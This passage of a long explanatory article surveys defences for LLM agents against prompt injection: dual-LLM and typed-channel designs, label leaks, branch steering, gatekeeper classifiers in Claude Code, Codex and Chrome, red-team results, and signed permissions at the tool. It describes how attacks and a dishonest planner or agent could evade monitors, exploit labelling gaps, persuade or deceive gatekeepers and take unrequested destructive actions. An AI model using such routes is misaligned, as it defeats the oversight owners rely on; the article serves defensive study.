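|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies let many tools run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o struggled to use the stored values. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so current ones would probably lose less performance.

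Hiding data can also lead to worse decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transactions' descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them and the planner saw only amounts and dates. The planner decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at what the payment was for, which no policy prohibited.

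### Gaps in the labels

Labels protect a system only if the software tracks every route by which information can travel. Garby and colleagues found two routes that CaMeL misses. In one, CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but the program can also reveal a secret by leaving it unchanged. In a simplified version of their example, a variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program sets it to false only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays true and keeps its public label. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

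The other leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit about a secret, so an attacker who can cause many reruns can extract the secret one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the labelling gap.

Refusals can leak private data in a simpler way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of dual-LLM agents, finds that an attacker who sees the contents of a refused request may learn private data, while one who sees only which tool the system refused learns nothing. The shop's error messages should therefore leave out the values in a blocked request. The paper also confirms that labels that follow data but ignore the program's branches aren't enough for some plans.

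These are software faults that programmers can fix. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries labels forward and every exception to the rules must appear explicitly in the program. They verified the language's guarantee with a proof checker. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

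### The refund request in bits

FIDES's labels also record each value's type. A yes or no from an untrusted email is much less dangerous than a paragraph from the same email, so a policy might let the planner read the yes or no but not the paragraph.

If a channel delivers messages unaltered and allows *N* different messages, each message carries at most log₂ *N* bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this formula to set an upper limit on how much a manipulated model can leak. For the shop's refund request, the formula gives the following limits.

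| What the chat model can send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight reason codes | 8 | 3 |
| A whole-dollar amount from 0 to 100 | 101 | about 6.7 |
| All three together | 1,616 | about 10.7 |
| A paragraph of 60 words | about 10⁷² | about 240 |

The last row assumes the writer has 16 plausible choices for each word, or 4 bits per word. Real paragraphs vary, but most carry hundreds of bits.

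A builder can send each of the 1,616 forms to the executor with the same order record and see which ones trigger a payment. Being able to test every form, which would be impossible with paragraphs, is probably a bigger benefit than the small number of bits a form carries.

Some harmless-looking fields can carry a lot of information. An eight-digit order number carries about 26.6 bits, more than the other three fields combined, and would let the chat model request a refund on someone else's order. Ordinary code could take the number from the customer's login instead. The limit also applies to each message separately, so ten attempts at the form carry more than 100 bits and give the executor ten chances to make a mistake.

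The safety of short text fields is harder to judge. For a coding agent that has to use untrusted documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this is safe, because a creative attacker could choose a name that reads like an order to delete files. If names can contain lower-case letters, digits and underscores, 30 characters can hold up to 156 bits, enough for a short command.

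### Three agents with typed channels

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested channels that carry only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed set. They also kept lists of these values short, since a long list of numbers could encode text. Anything else had to stay in a stored value that the privileged agent couldn't read.

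The shopping agent had to use customer reviews, and any reviewer could plant an instruction in one. A quarantined model read each review and gave it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent received only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turned the other person's emails into choices from a fixed set of time slots.

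The bug-fixing agent needed a more elaborate form. The quarantined model read the bug report and returned a bug category, an estimate of the difficulty, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that had never read the report used the form to write three possible plans. A judge that had read the report picked the best plan, but could return only that plan's number. The privileged agent then fixed the bug using the form and the chosen plan.

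| Agent | Tasks completed, open channel | Tasks completed, typed channel | Attack success, open channel | Attack success, typed channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The typed channel did not reduce the agent's performance when a few numbers or time slots contained what it needed. Bug reports often include explanations that a category and some line numbers can't convey, and the agent fixed a third fewer bugs without them. Refunds, at least ordinary ones, seem more like scheduling than bug fixing.

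The researchers used only one planted text per agent, so the main support for the zeros is the argument that the permitted types can't express an instruction. That argument is convincing for the privileged agent, but the calendar agent also copied a stored description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it. Another agent that later opened the calendar would read the description, including whatever the attacker had written in it.

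### What one false bit can do

A narrow channel removes persuasion because the form has no space for the chat model to mention the customer's ten years of loyalty or threaten to report the executor. But the chat model can still select "parcel lost" when the customer has the parcel. Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent misinformation or deception, and in Smith and colleagues' experiments deception was the more effective way to win approval.

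A narrow channel can make lying easier. Smith and colleagues' gatekeepers still rejected more than half of the flawed requests when the sender lied, but an executor that pays whenever the form is complete will pay on a false form too, because it has nothing to check the form against.

Sometimes the remaining risk is acceptable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In their map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can plant instructions that get a file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by writing a fake invoice. The design prevents planted instructions from achieving more than this, so what remains is ordinary invoice fraud, which the department had to guard against anyway.

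False information is more dangerous when it determines what the system does next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the dual-LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a program with many branches before either model sees the screen, and a quarantined model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible. An attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which branch it takes, which the paper calls branch steering. The researchers did this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner and led the agent to another website, and with tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels.

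One defence compared the screen with the page's underlying code, and another used a second model to check the first. The pixel attack got past both. The code comparison stopped some fake banners but not others, and the second model had trouble telling fake banners from real ones without also flagging harmless pages.

The shop's procedure might be to refund the customer if the carrier confirms the loss and otherwise to open an investigation. Both branches are legitimate, but a forged email can trigger the refund by making the chat model answer "yes". This run would count as secure under CaMeL unless a policy restricted where the answer could come from. Peters-Gill and colleagues explicitly allow this kind of steering in their definition of security.

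Ordinary code could instead get the deciding bit from the carrier's system, leaving the chat model to report only that the customer wants a refund. If the carrier has no record either way, the decision has to depend on someone's claim, and narrowing the channel won't make that claim more reliable.

### Tasks that become impossible or expensive

Costa and colleagues classify tasks by how much the planner has to know. Some tasks, such as forwarding the three latest emails, don't require the planner to read anything. Others, such as summarising the emails before forwarding them, require a model to process untrusted text, but the plan doesn't depend on that text. In the remaining tasks, the right actions depend on what the text says. Such tasks made up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

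Some of these tasks can still work with a typed channel. If the task is to create a calendar event when an email contains a meeting request, the planner needs only a yes or no from the quarantined model, and the event's details can remain in a stored value. But a request to complete today's items on a to-do list may require doing whatever is written there. If untrusted people can add items, no design can follow the list without letting strangers give the agent instructions. The builder has to limit the items to a set of known tasks or have a person approve them. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES refused were like this, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

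Even when a plan can be written in advance, committing to it before seeing any data causes failures. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures on ordinary tasks to this. Some tasks needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program, which was already written, continued with the wrong data. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered success by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

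Computer use is much harder to plan. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and about half of a typical plan never ran. Their isolated system kept up to 57% of the performance of an ordinary Claude agent when each task allowed five attempts and counted as solved if any of them succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A FIDES version, which calls the planner again with the whole history at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

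Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe while they depend on current kinds of language model, and that developers should build agents for narrower jobs. A refund executor is already that narrow, so it can probably use these designs without losing much usefulness. An assistant that has to handle whatever comes up in an inbox would become much less useful.

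### A planner with bad aims

All of these designs protect the privileged model from outsiders but assume that it is trying to do what it should. In their threat model, Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages, the system's configuration and the models as trusted. Foerster and colleagues assume that an attacker can't influence the planner.

If the planner has a goal of its own, isolating it doesn't help, because it has the tools and writes the program, and the interpreter carries out whatever the program contains. The labels don't help much either, because they record only where data came from. A planner that prioritized closing complaints over the shop's money could write a program that refunds every customer to their original card, using the amount in the order record, and every value would be trusted. It could also write a program that exploits the gap Garby and colleagues found,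 which a planner only trying to process a refund would have little reason to do.

An ordinary mistake by a model has the same effect. Costa and colleagues note that models can misread a user's intentions or make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

A chat model with its own goal therefore has much less control over the system if the builder places it on the quarantined side of the boundary. There, it can send only the forms that the channel allows, and the executor checks them regardless of the model's goal. On the privileged side, it would decide which steps the system takes. For refunds, the shop can avoid using a privileged model by having programmers write the procedure, but this isn't practical when every request needs a different plan.

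Someone else can at least examine a written plan before anything happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic check of this kind to CaMeL. Before any tool runs, the software converts the planner's program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules about the order of events. One example, from a security team's work, is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. The shop could require the program to look up the delivery record before any payment. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planner, which can revise the program. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

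This would catch a dishonest planner that skipped the lookup, but not one that looked up the record and then ignored it, unless another rule covered that. The builder has to foresee each kind of misconduct. To catch misconduct the builder didn't foresee, the system needs a check that doesn't depend on the planner being honest, such as a second model that judges each proposed action, as the critic in Google's Chrome browser does, or a payment tool that requires a signed approval.

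## Choosing what a gatekeeper model is shown

A gatekeeper can catch misconduct that no rule anticipated, but only if it has enough information about the proposed action, and anything it reads might mislead it. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, lists this among the main problems in designing a gatekeeper. With too little information, a gatekeeper misses important details. More information makes it slower, more expensive to run, less reliable and more exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all deployed gatekeepers, and each gives its model different information.

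### Three deployed gatekeepers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a model handles most of the approvals users would otherwise give by hand. Ordinary code first allows actions with little potential for harm, such as file searches and edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the gatekeeper model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or anything the tools returned.

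OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for approval, and a feature called Auto-review can send the request to a second model instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed. OpenAI leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, but rarely does.

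*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the gatekeeper for the agent in Google's browser. A planning model reads web pages and chooses the next step, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether that step serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if it doesn't. The critic receives only metadata about the step.

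| What the gatekeeper receives | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the user | Messages | Messages | Stated goal |
| From the agent | Tool calls only | Tool calls and visible updates | Metadata about the proposed step |
| From tools and web pages | Nothing | Relevant results | No unfiltered web content |

OpenAI's reviewer has the most context and is also the easiest to reach with an argument or a planted instruction, while Google's critic is the hardest to reach. Parker accepts the critic's more limited context because its job is simpler than the planner's. That seems reasonable for a click on a shopping site but would be harder to justify for a coding agent, because whether deleting a folder does harm depends on what is in the folder and what the user asked for. Parker gives no error rates for the critic, so there is no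 way to tell how much it misses because of its limited context.

### Why Anthropic withholds the agent's words

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the classifier has to judge the command itself and the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. An agent about to delete some files might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the files were definitely its own. An overeager agent could make both claims sincerely. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, senders won approval for flawed requests even without detectable falsehoods, which suggests that the worry about persuasion is justified.

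Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input because injected instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier can reject this action without reading the file, because nothing the user asked for justifies sending passwords there. To succeed, an attack has to make the agent take an action that looks acceptable to a model that hasn't read the attacker's text. The agent still reads the file, so another component scans tool results first and adds a warning if they look like an injection.

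Anthropic chose to show the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after trying other combinations. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of dangerous actions that overeager agents had attempted in real sessions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

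This only modestly supports withholding the agent's words. The article gives no figures for the alternatives, and the test set contained only 52 actions. Anthropic also added the prose and the tool results at the same time, so the test doesn't show which of them worsened performance. The article suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. If length was the main problem, a model that handles long inputs better might do equally well with the full transcript, although it could still be persuaded.

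Withholding the reasoning also has a drawback, because a gatekeeper that judges only actions would approve a harmless-looking step even if the agent had written down an improper aim. Conversely, an agent may conceal its aim but take an action that breaks a rule. Anthropic therefore regards checking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. One way to combine them would be to let another model read the reasoning but allow it only to raise an alarm. A persuasive argument might stop that model from raising an alarm, but could not get an action approved.

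OpenAI also withholds the agent's hidden reasoning from its reviewer, but lets the reviewer read what the agent has told the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that OpenAI separated the roles because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. A reviewer with a narrow job doesn't have that pressure, and developers can test it separately. They warn, however, that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

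### Values of unknown origin

A classifier that can't read tool results often can't tell where a value came from. In the "cancel my job" incident, the tool call would have looked the same whether the agent had found the job's number in a list of the user's own jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March 2026 in return for better protection against injection.

Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts, mostly through software, which gives the agent no chance to argue. According to its current documentation, Claude Code runs its own check for unsaved work before any command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. Developers can also attach notes to a tool's result, which the classifier reads as information from the application.

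The classifier now also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that users keep with a project. This is riskier, because on a shared project someone else may have written part of the file. But the classifier no longer receives the agent's file reads and searches, which change nothing.

One of the default rules blocks an action when a value is missing. For example, if a command deletes the folder a variable refers to and the classifier can't find out which folder that is, it blocks the command until the user names the folder or the agent repeats the command with the full path. This works for folders because a path usually shows what the agent is about to delete. A job number doesn't show whose job it is, so writing it out would not help. A label like those in CaMeL could fill that gap by recording that the number came from a list of the user's own jobs, without exposing the classifier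 to the list.

### A cautious first pass

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the same model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second output is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system rarely runs the second.

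Anthropic tested both stages in March, with the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ordinary actions were tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The leaks were artificial attempts to send private data outside, many disguised.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
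| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can release some of them but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It released about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the first stage had blocked, but also about 39 of the leaks. The classifier was therefore more permissive when it reasoned carefully, but it was also no longer told to block when in doubt, which may explain much of the change.

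A builder can choose a different balance. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, so blocking 8.5% of them would make it nearly unusable. If the same rates held for refunds, a shop that issues 50 a day could use the strict first stage alone and have an employee review the roughly four honest refunds it would wrongly block each day.

The 17% is the most important figure and also the least certain. It comes from nine misses out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample contains only dangerous actions that somebody noticed, and Anthropic used it to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% in particular probably makes that stage look somewhat better than it is.

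OpenAI's figures look similar but come from different tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The injection figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, mostly because the reviewer judged the extra cases not serious enough to block. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with those judgments. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer seldom interrupts, but it doesn't show that those approvals were right, because users approve almost everything.

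### Mistaken consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it detected that a command would overwrite a project's shared history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as consent. That request could include overwriting the history but doesn't mention it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next one.

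Consent is harder to judge than danger because it depends on what the user meant. The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they count "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. But almost any action an overeager agent takes has some connection with the request, so the user's messages nearly always contain a sentence that looks like approval. This may explain why the version that wasn't shown user messages missed the fewest dangerous actions. It couldn't mistake such a sentence for approval, though it also couldn't recognise real permission.

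In March, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but had found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under its current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) is not enough, because the user hasn't said which branch. An approval normally covers one action, and the classifier then blocks the next one again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts some actions, such as sending secrets outside, in a category the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

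A user can also make the classifier stricter by stating a limit. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes that it would otherwise allow. If the limit has a condition, the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time and stores no rule, so the limit may be lost when the software shortens old messages to save space in a long session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces.

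OpenAI leaves less to interpretation. After a denial, the user can pick that exact action from a list and approve it for one retry. Auto-review receives the approval in its context but may still refuse if its policy doesn't let the user authorize the action. This removes most of the doubt about what the user agreed to, but someone has to be there to pick the action. Apollo Research considers informed consent an unsolved problem for agents that work for hours or days, because asking for it interrupts the work.

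All of this assumes that the user has the authority to consent, but the shop's customers don't have that authority. A gatekeeper for refunds therefore needs to see the shop's policy and the delivery record instead of the user's messages, which Claude Code's classifier sees. It needs the chat model's account of the case least.

### After a refusal

A blocked agent normally continues working. In auto mode, it receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. A mistaken block therefore does little harm, since the agent usually needs only one more attempt. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials.

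It also gives a bad request extra chances, like those Smith and colleagues' senders had. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). However, an agent that takes the refusal seriously will try something safer. Both companies limit the number of refusals. Auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

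These limits help less when nobody is there. In March, Anthropic's system ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action is still blocked, but the agent carries on. A builder who leaves an agent running overnight may prefer the older behaviour.

Gatekeepers also differ in how much they explain a refusal. Codex sends the agent the reviewer's reasons, and Chrome's critic gives the planner feedback for replanning. In most auto mode sessions, the agent learns only which rule it broke. Reasons help an honest agent find an acceptable alternative, but they would also help a dishonest one reword its next request. The shorter reply therefore seems safer when the builder doesn't trust the agent.

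### Checks at each handoff

Showing the classifier the user's messages helps only if the user wrote them, and in a subagent's context the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would be. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. This is the best point to notice that the orchestrator has expanded "clean up old branches" into an order to delete every branch on the server.

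The classifier then checks the subagent's actions one by one, under the same rules it applies to the orchestrator's actions. It checks again when the subagent finishes, because even a subagent given a harmless task may have read an injected instruction along the way. This last check covers everything the subagent did and, according to the current documentation, its final report.

If the final check finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. This preserves useful work when the warning is mistaken. But in Triedman and colleagues' experiments on older models, the orchestrator had code run even after an agent warned that it was malicious. An orchestrator that ignores the warning could act on a false report, though the classifier would still check each resulting action.

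Anthropic has also added a check on messages that agents send one another while they work. In all these handoff checks, the classifier has to read prose that an agent wrote, because that prose is what is being handed over. The checks therefore protect less against persuasion than the checks on commands do. In the shop, a form with fixed fields would avoid the problem because it would contain no prose.

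### Compared with human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans in August 2026 and published new evidence to justify the change. In the largest study, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the research company replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

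The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study shows convincingly that people who approve prompts all day stop reading them. It probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. But real users don't seem much more attentive. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts, while rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. The study also used commands that were clearly dangerous, so it provides little evidence about cases where consent was doubtful, which caused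 most of the misses in March.

Evidence from real sessions points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, so those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

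### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks that Anthropic had not received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

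Anthropic found that showing the classifier more of the transcript made it worse, but showing it more facts about the environment made it better. The kind of information a gatekeeper receives seems to matter more than the amount, although Anthropic changed the classifier's rules at the same time. The 7% miss rate comes from one collection of artificial attacks and, as Anthropic points out, does not predict the rate in ordinary use.

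Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against every model, and Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so that figure may no longer apply.

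The zero is weak evidence about the gatekeeper itself, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks switched off, attacks on them succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

The test is more informative about Auto-review, OpenAI's gatekeeper. About 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it, and about 42 succeeded with it. The gatekeeper and sandbox stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Some of the 42 may never have reached the gatekeeper, which checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

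The comparison between the companies isn't entirely fair to either design, for two reasons. The attackers optimised their text against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so no model in the test faced attacks written for it. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. The results therefore mostly compare the underlying models, as Anthropic acknowledges, and don't show whether a reviewer does better when it sees the agent's words.

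### A filter or a boundary

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when the feature first appeared, Willison (2026) objected that protections relying on AI are non-deterministic, and preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. An attacker can look for requests that the classifier gets wrong and keep using them, so a low average miss rate is less reassuring than it would be if mistakes occurred at random. A sandbox with no route to the attacker's server blocks the connection however the agent words its request.

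Willison also described a problem that no choice of transcript would fix. Auto mode's default rules let the agent install the software packages that a project already lists. On the day Willison wrote, someone had compromised one such package, LiteLLM. The command to install a compromised package can be the same as the command to install a safe one, so a gatekeeper that judges commands has no basis for blocking it.

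The August figures persuaded Willison (2026) that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, he also pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later that month, he wrote in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that a security researcher had reported an attack that got past auto mode in about 80% of attempts. Willison concluded that agents likely to face attackers should run only in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

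Anthropic's documentation is closer to this view than its publicity is. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", but the documentation for auto mode says that it doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Anthropic's security guide says that no system is completely immune and recommends virtual machines for work with outside web services. OpenAI likewise describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee", to be used with a well-designed sandbox.

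The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to rely on when the sandbox has to be loose. Anthropic built auto mode partly because strict sandboxes take a lot of work to maintain and interfere with tasks that need the network. For such tasks, a gatekeeper that stops most bad actions is much better than a person clicking "OK". But having a gatekeeper is a poor reason to give the agent access to anything the owner couldn't accept losing, because the owner should expect the gatekeeper to be wrong eventually.

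Google's design for Chrome also supplements the critic with fixed checks. Parker describes code that restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, so the agent can't send private data out in an invented address. Another check requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a list, regardless of the critic's verdict on the step.

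## Enforcing permission at the tool

A payment tool can apply a fixed check, much like Chrome's rule for banking sites. The executor may request any refund, but the tool's ordinary code pays only those with valid permission. If the chat model persuades the executor to make a bad request without permission, the tool rejects it and the shop loses nothing. The builder then has to worry less about how easily the executor is persuaded, and more about who can produce a valid permission and what it proves.

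### Three trust boundaries

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with three separate structures. The communication structure records which components can send messages to which. The authorisation structure lists the groups of signers who can jointly approve an action. The execution structure records which components can request an action from a tool, and whether the tool checks for approval before it commits.

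One component can be involved in all three, but it doesn't have to be. For example, the shop's chat model can deliver a signed approval to the executor without being able to sign one, and the executor can request a payment without being able to approve it.

An approval reaches the tool as a proof, which is a signed statement or a set of them. The tool's code checks three things:

- **Binding.** The signatures must cover this claim, this action, this order and the current version of its record. An approval for a $10 refund doesn't work for $100.
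- **Freshness.** The proof must fall within its stated time limits.
- **Signers.** The distinct signers must include at least one group that the shop's policy accepts.

The executor may read a description of the proof, but only the tool verifies the signatures, so no wording in the description can change the result.

### The authority cut

Suppose the shop accepts three possible signers for the claim that a parcel is lost: a model that reviews carrier records, a model that looks for fraud, and a support employee. If the policy requires only the carrier-records model's signature, an attacker who controls that model can sign a false claim and the tool will pay $100. If the policy requires any two of the three, the attacker also needs a signature from one of the other two, because the tool counts each signer only once, even if it signs ten times.

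Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest group of compromised signers that can authorise a false claim. If 𝒬 is the list of groups the policy accepts, the cut is the minimum of |*Q*| over all *Q* in 𝒬. It is one under the single-signer rule and two under the two-of-three rule.

The cut depends on the assumptions that each signer controls its own key, nobody can forge a signature, and honest signers never sign false claims without support. The last assumption is doubtful when the signers are models, because an honest model will sign a false claim if a sender deceives it, just as a compromised model would.

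The effect on the two-of-three rule can be large. If each signer has an independent 5% chance of signing a false claim, the chance that at least two of the three sign it is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. But Smith and colleagues' gatekeepers approved nearly 40% of flawed requests from senders told to deceive them. At 40%, the same formula gives about 35%, so a panel of easily fooled models is only slightly better than one. The signers may not be independent either, since all three could read the same forged email. A second signer that relies on different evidence is probably more useful than another copy of the same model.

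### Requests and commits

Zhu and colleagues measured how often models request actions they have no valid permission for. In one study of 48 tasks, each model faced 240 trials in which the claim was false and the proof was invalid. The model couldn't see the true state of affairs. It could request the protected action, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

Llama 4 Maverick requested the action in 54.2% of these trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool committed none of the requested actions.

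There were zero commits because the researchers wrote the tool to reject every invalid proof and gave the models no other way to act. The figure therefore does not measure the models' behavior, and it would not carry over to a shop whose executor could also reach the payment service directly. The request rates are more informative, because a test that counted only payments would have rated Llama and Claude as equally safe, although Llama relied on the tool to block its requests more than half of the time.

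Some defects in a proof are invisible to the model, so requesting an action with a bad proof is not always a failure of judgement. A model can notice an old date in the text, for example, but only the tool can detect a forged signature. In a separate study, the researchers tested ten kinds of defect, and only the reuse of an out-of-date proof had a large effect in at least three models. It lowered requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but by only 3.3 for Llama.

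In the 48-task study, the tool refused 257 requests. After each refusal, the researchers showed the model the true record, and the model chose a safe step every time. Sending the correct facts with a refusal therefore seems useful, though the test doesn't show that the models would have looked for those facts unprompted.

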